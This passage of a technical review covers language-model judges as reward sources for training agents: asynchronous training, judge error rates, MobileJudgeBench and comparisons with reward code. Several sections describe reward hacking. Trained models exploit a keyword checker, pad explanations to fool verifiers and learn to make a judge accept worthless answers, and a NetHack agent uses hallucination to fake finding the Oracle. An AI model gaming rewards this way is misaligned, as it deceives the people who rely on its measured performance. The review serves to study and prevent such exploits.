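Asynchronous training removes this wait. In *GLM-5*, one set of GPUs generates attempts continuously, with more than 1,000 in progress at once. Whenever enough attempts have finished, a second set of GPUs uses them to update the policy. After a fixed number of updates, the second set sends the new weights to the first.

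Here the attempts lag behind the policy because an older version of the agent produced them, whereas in ONI the reward lags behind the agent. One long attempt may even come from several versions. PPO and GRPO correct for small differences between versions by comparing each token's probability under the new and old policies, but keeping every old version to compute these probabilities would take too much memory.

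*GLM-5* instead stores the probability of each token when the agent writes it. During training, the algorithm divides the token's current probability by the stored one and ignores the token if the ratio is outside a set range. The system also stores the exact tokens rather than the finished text, because tokenizing the text again can produce slightly different tokens, and the reward for one action might then go to part of another.

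Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), many of whom later worked on ROSE, found in *RollArt* that training on attempts from the previous update while new ones were under way reached a target score 1.5 times as fast as a well-tuned system that waited for the new attempts to finish. RollArt itself was faster still because it also matched each task to suitable hardware and abandoned attempts that had become too old. Allowing attempts to be two updates old instead of one sped up early learning but slightly slowed progress later.

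### Whether judging or acting takes longer

When a judge gives one verdict per attempt on a long task, acting takes far more time than judging. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Producing the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even though it used four times as many GPUs as policy training did. In the ROSE experiments, the share was above 70% for a simple game and for ALFWorld.

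In *RollArt*, four GPUs ran a 7-billion-parameter judge for a programming agent and were busy only 7.4% of the time. In a second experiment, with mathematics tasks, Gao and colleagues moved the judge to a shared service and gave its four GPUs to the agent. The time needed to produce a batch of attempts fell from 158 seconds to 77.

More detailed judging takes longer. In *TRIAGE*, the judge must assign a role to every turn in a batch before the trainer can update the policy. In *RISED* (2026), a judge tags attempts to help choose which ones to train on, and a second model gives further guidance. A *RISED* training step takes 1.63 times as long as a GRPO step on the same number of attempts, and tagging adds the most waiting time. This ratio covers only time and leaves out the extra hardware, a separate server for the judge.

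Some of this delay is avoidable. The agent's GPUs are idle while a desktop program loads a page or opens a file. Wan and colleagues use these pauses to describe each screenshot and action in text, so that only the final verdict is left to produce when the attempt ends.

On short tasks, judging can take longer than acting. The agents in *CogEvol* (2026) write a single web page per attempt, and the system scores 64 pages before each update. Scoring them takes 55 to 81 seconds of a 120-second step, depending on the model being trained. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), which evaluates coding agents without training them, the agent finished a trivial task in 25 to 41 seconds, and three judges then took 128 to 178 seconds to assess the result.

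## How wrong labels change what the agent learns

An agent trains on the labels it receives, even when they are wrong. A false positive rewards it for a failure, and a false negative withholds the reward for a success. The harm depends partly on how often the annotator or judge makes these mistakes, but more on whether the agent can learn to cause them.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge's errors are random if they don't depend on what the agent did, such as when it mislabels one attempt in ten by chance. Systematic errors depend on some property of the attempt. For example, if a user asks a phone agent for the nearest car park and the judge accepts any car park, the judge will make the same mistake whenever the agent picks one that isn't the nearest, and the agent can learn to stop comparing distances.

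Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. A short calculation in their review shows why random errors partly average out. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of failures that the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of successes that it rejects. The average reward is then $\rho^+$ for a failure and $1 - \rho^-$ for a success, so the difference between them is

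$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so the agent learns only from the difference. Let $J$ be the share of successes the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. If the judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, $J$ is 0.7. A single update may favour failure, but over many attempts the updates favour success about 70% as strongly as they would with perfect labels. At $J = 0$ the labels contain no information, and below zero they favour failure. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the exact factor.

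Some models learn well despite a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the trainer reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the trainer reversed 30%, and in another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. $J$ was well above zero in all three cases, so it predicts the direction of learning much better than the final result.

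Systematic errors can be far worse than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word and truly solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Some systematic errors are harmless because the agent cannot find a way to exploit them. Incomplete tests for a set of programming problems let some wrong programs pass, which inflated the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed the results on new problems.

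Storing labels can turn a random error into a systematic one. For example, if ONI's annotator makes a single error, the wrong label stays in the label store, and the agent can learn to exploit it.

The error rate may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes look more convincing. Testing a judge on an untrained agent's attempts can therefore overestimate the judge's later accuracy. However, the cited judge was tested outside reinforcement learning, and the evidence in their review is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

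### Why false positives can weigh heavily

GRPO gives an attempt more credit when fewer attempts in its group earn a reward. For a group of eight, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of a rewarded attempt as

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that earned a reward. This version uses the sample standard deviation, so its values are slightly smaller than those in the earlier example with two successes.

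| Rewarded attempts out of eight | Advantage of each rewarded attempt | Advantage of each unrewarded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail. With correct labels, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. If the judge accepts one of the failures, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, the largest possible in a group of this size. If one attempt does succeed and the judge also accepts a failure, both get 1.62, so the mistake takes away about a third of the credit for the success.

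A false negative on the same task does less damage. If the judge rejects the only success, all the rewards are zero and the agent misses a chance to learn, but nothing pushes it in the wrong direction. On easy tasks, false negatives do more damage than false positives, because a single rejected success alongside seven rewarded ones gets −2.47. False positives therefore do the most damage on tasks the agent rarely completes, where a designer also most needs extra feedback. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread, as *GLM-5* does, reduces this difference but does not eliminate it. A lone rewarded attempt still gets 0.875, while each rewarded attempt gets 0.25 when six are rewarded.

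Lyu and colleagues saw this effect of difficulty when they compared 12 pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair used the same judge, but one trained on hard mathematics problems and the other on easy ones. The model learned to exploit the judge in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so a wrongly accepted answer had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, which may explain some of the difference in results. In general, a policy exploits a flaw when it already produces the relevant behaviour often enough and the judge accepts that behaviour.

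Language-model judges tend to produce false positives, meaning they accept wrong answers. On one mathematics test in the review by Gupta and Joshi, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, mostly because such checkers fail to recognise unusual formats. In a programming experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same value of $J$. The trained model scored 14.6 with mostly false positives, 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 20.8 with correct rewards.

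### Seven flawed verifiers with a known true reward

The damage done by a flawed reward is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true reward for each attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using a task for which a program can calculate the true reward. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control policy, a list of rules about what a piece of software may do, allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features decided the outcome. An explanation scores well if it cites those features and leaves out the others.

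They trained the model for 150 steps with this exact score, and then with seven kinds of flawed verifier while still measuring the exact score. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

| The verifier's flaw | Selection error | True score after training, from 0.73 at the start |
|---|---|---|
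| None | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Relies on a language model to find the cited features | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.64 |
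| Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Errors that preserved the ranking did no harm. The verifier with the missing rule scored the trained explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the model ended up about as good as with the exact score. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the spread, so if three attempts deserve 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the verifier gives them 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, the advantages are the same as with the correct scores. The evidence has small gaps, since one run with confused features fell slightly outside the range that Arunkumar and colleagues had set for "harmless", and they trained with the language-model judge only once.

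This tolerance applies to comparisons between attempts at the same task. But when the agent gets a reward at every step, as in Motif or ONI, even a constant error can change which behaviour is best.

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that did not penalise irrelevant features. With the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough, the model went from citing between five and six features to citing about eight, in cases where perhaps three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 on new policies while the true score fell to 0.67, but a designer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady improvement.

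The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation a reward of 1, because the model almost always stated the right decision. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. Random misreading weakened the signal at every step but never stopped learning entirely. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

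When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, they found the same overall pattern but less damage. The verifier that checked only for sufficient features reduced the model's performance by 0.22 in the original experiment and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ten later runs. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. They also trained no model larger than about 4 billion parameters, so their results are a safer guide to which errors are dangerous than to how much damage those errors do.

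### Judges of phone agents

Judging an agent that operates a phone is harder than checking an explanation because the evidence is spread over many screens. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench to measure how well language models judge these agents. Four agents attempted 289 tasks in 59 Android apps, which produced 931 trajectories. Nine graduate students, two to four per trajectory, labelled 492 as successes and 439 as failures, settling disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, any two annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

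Six judging methods, each with five different language models, gave 30 judges in total:

| Method | What the judge sees | Accuracy | Tokens per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 85% to 91% | 3,400 to 14,300 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 80% to 91% | 12,900 to 42,200 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, list of screen elements and a summary of the steps | 83% to 89% | 3,100 to 6,000 |
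| AndroidArena | Actions and screen elements as text | 79% to 88% | 6,200 to 12,600 |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its screen elements | 76% to 84% | 1,600 to 4,200 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of subgoals | 78% to 84% | 13,300 to 63,800 |

The 30 accuracy scores ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and more complex methods were not reliably more accurate. With every model, the simple baseline, which Wang and colleagues designed themselves, was either the most accurate method or within 1.2 points of the best. Seeing the whole attempt made more difference than added complexity. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline's accuracy rose from 83.8% with only the final screenshot to 90.8% with up to 48 screenshots. A small judge trained for this kind of work can still do poorly on tasks unlike those it was trained on. One trained on website tasks scored 76.3%, lower than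 all 30 scores.

Different models made opposite mistakes as judges. Wang and colleagues looked at trajectories that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such trajectories were successes that the judges rejected, often because the proof appeared midway through the attempt rather than on the last screen. With Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the judges had accepted failures in 71 of 78 cases, often because they overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a partly completed task. Because these mistakes are systematic, an agent could learn from them to ignore conditions.

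They then used the simple baseline to train an agent with 7 billion parameters on the easier tasks of AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks. A training run of 300 steps has 4,800 attempts. At 3,500 tokens each, judging them takes about 17 million tokens, or $17 at the illustrative price of $1 per million. One agent trained with AndroidWorld's own rule-based checker, and three trained with different models as the judge. The published percentages for the benchmark's 205 AndroidWorld trajectories make it possible to work out how many mistakes each reward source made:

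| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Failures accepted, of 127 | Successes rejected, of 78 | Best success rate, easier tasks | Best, all 116 tasks | Final, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 1 | 10 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 11 | 5 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 4 | 19 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 88.8% | 18 | 5 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

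More accurate judges produced better agents. The gap between agents trained with the rule-based checker and those trained with the judges is probably overstated, because the same checker measured their final success. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the checker's result as an upper bound.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 mistakes, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision, so a larger share of the attempts it accepted were real successes. The agent trained on its labels scored 2.7 points higher on the easier tasks, which fits the idea that false positives do more harm than false negatives. But the difference appears only when each agent is measured at its best checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks, and Wang and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

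From the counts in the table, $J$ is 0.79 for Qwen and 0.72 for GPT-5.2, so if all errors were random, Qwen's agent should have learned a little faster. It never came out ahead, and even a tie is some evidence that the errors were not all random. However, the reported computing time suggests only one training run for each reward source, with three random seeds for the evaluation, so differences of two or three points could easily come from chance.

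Gupta and Joshi wrote in October that there were no training studies of judges for agents yet. They seem to have missed this one, though it is only a single experiment with one agent and one judging method.

### The Oracle that was not there

A reward can also fail when the language model's labels are sensible. For example, most of Motif's successes on NetHack's Oracle task came from a loophole. Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level of the dungeon, even though the Oracle lives below the fifth.

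The agent first survived for thousands of steps until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made the hero hallucinate. While the hero hallucinates, the game shows monsters with the symbols of other creatures. The agent then found another monster and stayed close to it without attacking, even when the monster attacked the hero. If the hero lived long enough, the game eventually showed that monster as the Oracle. The environment checks only whether the Oracle's symbol appears next to the hero, so it marked the task complete and gave the agent 50 points.

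The environment's reward was flawed because its check accepted a hallucinated Oracle. The intrinsic reward from the language model's labels encouraged ordinary good play, not finding the Oracle, and an agent trained on it alone fought monsters and stayed alive. An agent trained only on the environment's reward never found the loophole because it did not survive long enough. An agent trained on both rewards had the skill to reach the loophole and a reason to use it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour together.

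They also reworded the annotator's prompt, keeping almost the same meaning. The agent trained on the new labels went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, as intended. The rewording had altered some preferences, which changed the intrinsic reward and then the strategy the agent happened to find. On the score task, the choice of prompt made no significant difference.

Rewording the prompt therefore left the faulty check in place, and nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which would lead to the loophole. More accurate labels might not have helped, since the labels were not the problem. Potential-based shaping would not have closed the loophole either, because it preserves whatever policy is best under the environment's reward, and the hallucination earned that reward as a success. The direct fix is to correct the check. When Klissarov and colleagues counted only successes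 without hallucination, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

### Voting and stricter thresholds

Asking for a label several times worked well against random errors in Lin's maze experiments, where the mistakes were independent, but real judges share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

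MobileJudgeBench shows what voting buys for phone agents. Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of all six methods with GPT-5-mini and varied the number of votes needed to accept an attempt:

| Rule for accepting an attempt | Accepted attempts that really succeeded | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline alone | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| At least 3 of 6 votes | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| At least 4 of 6 votes | 92.6% | 84.1% |
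| At least 5 of 6 votes | 95.1% | 67.4% |

Requiring three votes from the six methods is hardly better than using the simple baseline alone, yet running all six takes about 59,000 tokens per trajectory instead of 3,500. Requiring five votes removes more than half of the false positives but also rejects a third of the real successes. On a hard task with one success in eight attempts, the agent would then often learn nothing because its only success would be rejected. A designer might accept this if the agent has begun to exploit the judge, but would probably not want it from the start. These figures come from stored trajectories, and nobody has shown that an agent trained with this vote learns better.

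A threshold can also be too strict. The A3 method that checks subgoals normally accepts an attempt only if every subgoal is complete. Requiring only 80% of them raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%, because the judge recognised more of the real successes. But more of the accepted attempts were failures, so the stricter version might still be the safer reward. The judge's stated confidence doesn't help in choosing between them, since the simple baseline reported high confidence in at least 95% of its verdicts with every model.

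### Declined labels

Motif lets its annotator decline to choose, because a withheld label cannot be wrong. Klissarov and colleagues did not train an agent without this option, so its effect is unknown. The option also does little if the annotator hardly ever uses it, as was the case with Ovis2, the annotator in Müller and Kudenko's work.

A designer can instead detect unreliable labels by checking whether a judge grades equivalent answers consistently. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a large open-weight model for coding and other agent tasks. If a judge gave different grades to the same or equivalent answers, the company removed the question from training. It also rewrote some questions to state the required precision and units, because a judge might otherwise accept 3.51 m/s on one occasion and reject it on another when the reference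 answer was 3.5 m/s. Rewriting the question prevents this error before any judge sees an answer. But the consistency check doesn't detect a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### A second judge

Systematic errors need a check that does not share the judge's weakness. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps. While developing it, the researchers trained an agent with a reward that relied partly on a language-model judge, and the agent learned to make the judge accept worthless answers. They then added a second, task-independent check on the style of the answer, which stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments.

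Their full verifier also uses the language model to judge only flexible parts, such as the wording of a message. Ordinary code checks everything that has an exact answer, such as which email the agent replied to and whether it acted in the right order and in time. On 450 trajectories with human labels, 99% of the attempts that this verifier accepted were real successes. When a language model judged everything from a prompt that listed the same criteria, the figure was 53%, so nearly half of its rewards would have gone to failures. The full verifier needs a reference solution for every task, which takes people a lot of work to write.

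When Reflection AI trained an agent on office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, one judge scored the finished files. Throughout training, a second "integrity judge" read how the agent had produced them and set the reward to zero if the agent had taken or tried to take a shortcut. The company's report shows that a large developer uses this method, but it doesn't show how well the method works because it doesn't compare training with and without the integrity judge.

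Training the judge on known exploits can help for a while. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A later search still found new exploits, which the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

If a reliable but expensive check exists, another option is to use it for occasional rewards. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough for a stalled model to improve, though slowly. Preventing a complete collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the behaviour that the flawed checker rewarded.

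### Rubrics that change during training

Many judges score an attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good result. A rubric can be wrong even if the judge applies it perfectly. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on medical questions with a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share did not grow. But the rubric was still missing criteria, and when other judges compared the answers without any rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4% of the questions.

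Reflection AI looked for gaps in its rubrics by having two judges assess the same finished work. One checked it against the rubric, and the other judged whether it achieved the task's purpose. If they disagreed, the rubric might have left something out. The company also gave other models the task and its rubric and asked them to earn credit without doing the work.

These checks continued during training. Staff and models audited the agent's attempts for new shortcuts and used what they found to revise the tasks, the rubrics and the integrity judge. Tasks with a credible shortcut were removed from the training set until they had been repaired and retested. Auditing during training is sensible because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which can expose errors that no test before training could reveal. But the revisions keep changing the reward, as in ONI, so scores from before and after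 a revision are not directly comparable. The report gives no measurement of how much the revisions improved the final model.

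## Labelling compared with other ways to use a language model

A designer can use a language model's knowledge without asking it for labels. The model can write the reward function as code, a program can compare captions with a goal text, or the model can play the game itself. The designer can also leave out the language model and reward novelty instead.

| Approach | What it needs | Language-model queries | Where it tends to fail |
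|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and a reward model | Captions or images, and a goal in words | One per 2,500 steps in ONI, none while Motif's agent trains | Unfamiliar rules, captions that leave out what matters |
| Reward code | Readable variables, and a goal that code can express | A few, between training runs | Images and free text |
| Text similarity | Captions and a goal text | None with stored word vectors | Goals that include things to avoid |
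| Direct play | Observations the model can read, and a way to act | One per action, skill or program | Cost and speed over many steps |
| Novelty bonus | Observations only | None | Large environments full of useless novelty |

### Reward code

Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems from 2023, have a language model write the reward function as a program. The model gets a description of the task and either the environment's source code or a detailed list of its variables. For a robot opening a drawer, the program might reward how far the drawer has moved and subtract the distance between the gripper and the handle. Zheng and colleagues describe how an agent trains on this reward and the model then revises the program using statistics from the training run.

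The program takes almost no compute to run at each step, because it only does a little arithmetic. Revising it takes more compute and time, since someone has to train an agent on each version to see how well it works. At ONI's speed, ten full training runs in a row would take more than a week.

The program also needs variables it can read. NetHack reports the hero's depth, gold and health as numbers, which code can easily reward, but messages are harder to use. A rule that rewards any message containing "You kill" would cover hundreds of monsters, but it would also reward killing the hero's pet, so the model would have to include such exceptions when writing the code. Zheng and colleagues consider it unclear how reward code could handle free text or images.

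In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues measured how much help reward code needs on simulated robot tasks:

| Source of the reward | What the reward is based on | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Readings of the robot's state | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Readings of the robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
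| Code by Llama 3 70B | Readings of the robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| Preference labels by PaliGemma | Images | No demonstrations or state readings | 72% |

The three best results are roughly tied, since their margins of error are six to eight points. PaliGemma is much smaller than GPT-4o, though it needed extra training on captions before its labels were useful for the sweeping task. Current models write much better code than GPT-4o did and would probably need less help, but they would still need something for the code to measure.

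Where code works as a reward function, it is easier to check than a reward model, because a designer can read the whole function and correct a faulty line before any agent trains on it.

### Similarity to a goal text

ELLM, another system from 2023, has a language model suggest goals and rewards the agent when its caption is close in meaning to one of them. This takes a language-model call for every observation, so Zheng and colleagues instead compared ONI with the word-similarity reward, which needs less computation.

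The cheaper reward adds up a stored vector, or list of numbers, for each word. If $e(c_t)$ is the sum for the caption and $e(g)$ the sum for the goal text, the reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \frac{1}{N(c_t)^3} \cdot \frac{e(c_t) \cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c_t) \rVert \, \lVert e(g) \rVert}$$

The first factor divides by the episodic count, as Motif and ONI also do. The second is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

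This reward nearly matched Motif and ONI on the standard tasks and was also competitive when the agents received no reward from the game. The default goal text mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs, and many useful messages early in the game contain related words, so word similarity may be enough to identify those messages.

The similarity reward failed in the steering experiment, where it produced nearly identical agents for gold without combat and combat without gold.

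A simplified example shows why. Suppose "gold" has the vector (1, 0), "kill" has (0, 1), and every other word has (0, 0). Both goals mention gold and killing, so the word vectors in each add up to (1, 1). A message about finding gold then has a similarity of 0.71 to either goal, and so does a message about killing a newt. Real vectors have many more numbers, and words such as "never" have nonzero vectors of their own. But adding the vector for "never" to the sum does not reverse the vectors of the words that follow it.

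ONI's agents did pursue different goals, although its prompts also included relabelled examples to help. The paper is inconsistent about which version of ONI it used, naming retrieval in the text and classification in a figure caption. In either version, the annotator could process "do not kill monsters" as a whole sentence, unlike the similarity score.

The 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues suggests that a better text encoder may not be the solution. They used a small sentence encoder for text and an image-and-text encoder for pictures, and similarity gave the worst results of the four kinds of reward they tested. This seems to conflict with the good results from simpler word vectors on NetHack. The encoders differed, but neither experiment shows whether that caused the difference in results.

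### Letting the model choose the actions

The strongest argument for labelling used to be that language models were poor players. Klissarov and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking GPT-4o to choose every action. They gave it worked examples, asked it to reason step by step and had it criticise its own plans. For comparison, they trained small agents on preference labels from the open models Llama 3 and PaliGemma. They also tested how often a language model could predict the next observation:

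| Domain | A typical action | GPT-4o as the player | Next observation predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Click a button or type text | As good as the agent trained on labels | 65% |
| Wordle | Guess a word | Well below it | 28% |
| NetHack | Move one square | Well below it | 0% |
| Robot arm | Make a small movement | Well below it | Not tested |

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o played badly because it did not understand what its actions would do. The prediction test is weak evidence for this in NetHack, because chance affects many outcomes and even an expert could rarely predict the whole next screen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro played about as badly, so the weakness was not limited to GPT-4o.

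After a million environment steps, a language model trained to act reached a success rate of 9% with reinforcement learning alone and 87% by copying expert play. A small agent trained on labels reached 72% without the expert data, using less than a two-hundredth of the computation of either method. In a separate robot experiment, training a model to choose actions made it lose much of its general knowledge, while training it to caption images for labelling caused little loss.

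These results no longer reflect how well models can play games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models win more than 90% of games at the card game's easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Only months earlier, they could barely win. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents started in a new world with the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths, without human intervention.

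On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model wrote its own software for reading the screen, sending commands and keeping notes, and could consult the game's source code. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns.

The software around a model makes a large difference to how well it plays. On the BALROG benchmark, a game's progression score is the share of human games reaching a similar depth and experience level that went on to win. The benchmark's standard set-up shows the model only its last 16 observations, and GPT-6 Astra's best game out of five with it scored 20.6%. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an older model, GPT-5.6, coding tools and a searchable log of everything that had happened. Its best first game scored 25.7%. When it played five games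 in a row and kept the log, its best game scored 40.8%, though all five used the same random seed, so knowledge of the dungeon may have carried over.

Less capable models still play badly when they have to choose every command. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports averages for 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-5, none of them trained for the game:

| | Single commands | Skills and commands | Skills only |
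|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Tokens per game | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills are programs for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and they reduce the number of model calls by a factor of about five. GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without them. In Minecraft, the agents wrote 2,783 such programs themselves, or roughly one per agent every two minutes. Code can therefore carry out most of the steps when the language model playing the game is slow, much as a reward model does most of the judging when the language model providing labels is slow.

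Small language models can also learn to play with these skills. After training on the game score, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average depth of 5.5 levels with skills and 1.5 with single commands. When trained without a reward from the game, ONI's agents got no deeper than about the third level on average. The comparison is rough, because people wrote the 78 skills and the game score rewards going down. Still, it shows that labelling is no longer the obvious way to give a NetHack agent a language model's knowledge.

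### Novelty bonuses without a language model

Novelty bonuses don't need captions, goal text or an annotator, and they require little computation per step. Zheng and colleagues note that they work well in small environments but fail in ones too large to explore exhaustively.

The Motif experiments fit this. Klissarov and colleagues got the best final result for the second level with random network distillation, but no successes with it for the third or fourth. Two other novelty methods, E3B and NovelD, did no better than it. Exploring more helps an agent that will probably find the stairs by chance anyway, but deeper in the dungeon the agent also has to learn which new things are worth pursuing.

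A language model can judge novelty too. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues removed the episodic count from their NetHack reward and had the annotator compare pairs of short observation sequences instead of pairs of single observations. They prompted it to avoid repetitive sequences. The agents did about as well as with the count, but only if the labels were collected during training and the reward model was given the recent history. Performance collapsed when the labels were collected beforehand. This is some of the best evidence for ONI's approach of labelling as the agent learns, at least when the reward has to encourage exploration.

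Sometimes an agent needs neither labels nor a language model. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a policy with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps. Craftax is a fast game with crafting, combat and a dungeon, and it rewards the player for many achievements. The policy earned 71% of the maximum return and learned to make armour and cast fireballs. When the environment already rewards intermediate steps, more training may be a better use of the hardware than running an annotator.

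### When labelling is the better choice

Labelling makes most sense when environment steps are fast and the agent needs very many of them. NetHack runs at tens of thousands of steps per second on one machine, so a small agent can practise far more than would be practical for a language model. This advantage mostly disappears on a website or desktop, where each step takes seconds.

The goal should be easy to describe in words but hard to code. "Make progress without hurting your pet" is a good candidate. "Move the cube to these coordinates" is not, because a simulator can measure the distance to the cube exactly and an annotator looking at pictures would only add errors.

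The annotator also needs a description that contains the relevant details, and enough knowledge to judge them. Missing knowledge is sometimes easy to supply. For the altered version of Wordle, adding hints about the new rules to the prompt made the language model's preferences accurate again. An incomplete description is harder to fix, because the annotator cannot judge an event that the caption leaves out.

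The last condition is a need for a small, fast policy. By the estimate used earlier, ONI's annotator processes about 490 million tokens in a training run. The models in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* would use that many in about 73 games with single commands, or 280 with skills. After training, ONI's policy can play any number of games without a language model. This matters for a robot that has to react many times a second, or a game studio that wants thousands of computer-controlled characters. A frontier model with good tools is now the better choice for someone who wants one NetHack game played as well as possible, since no agent trained on labels has come close to winning.
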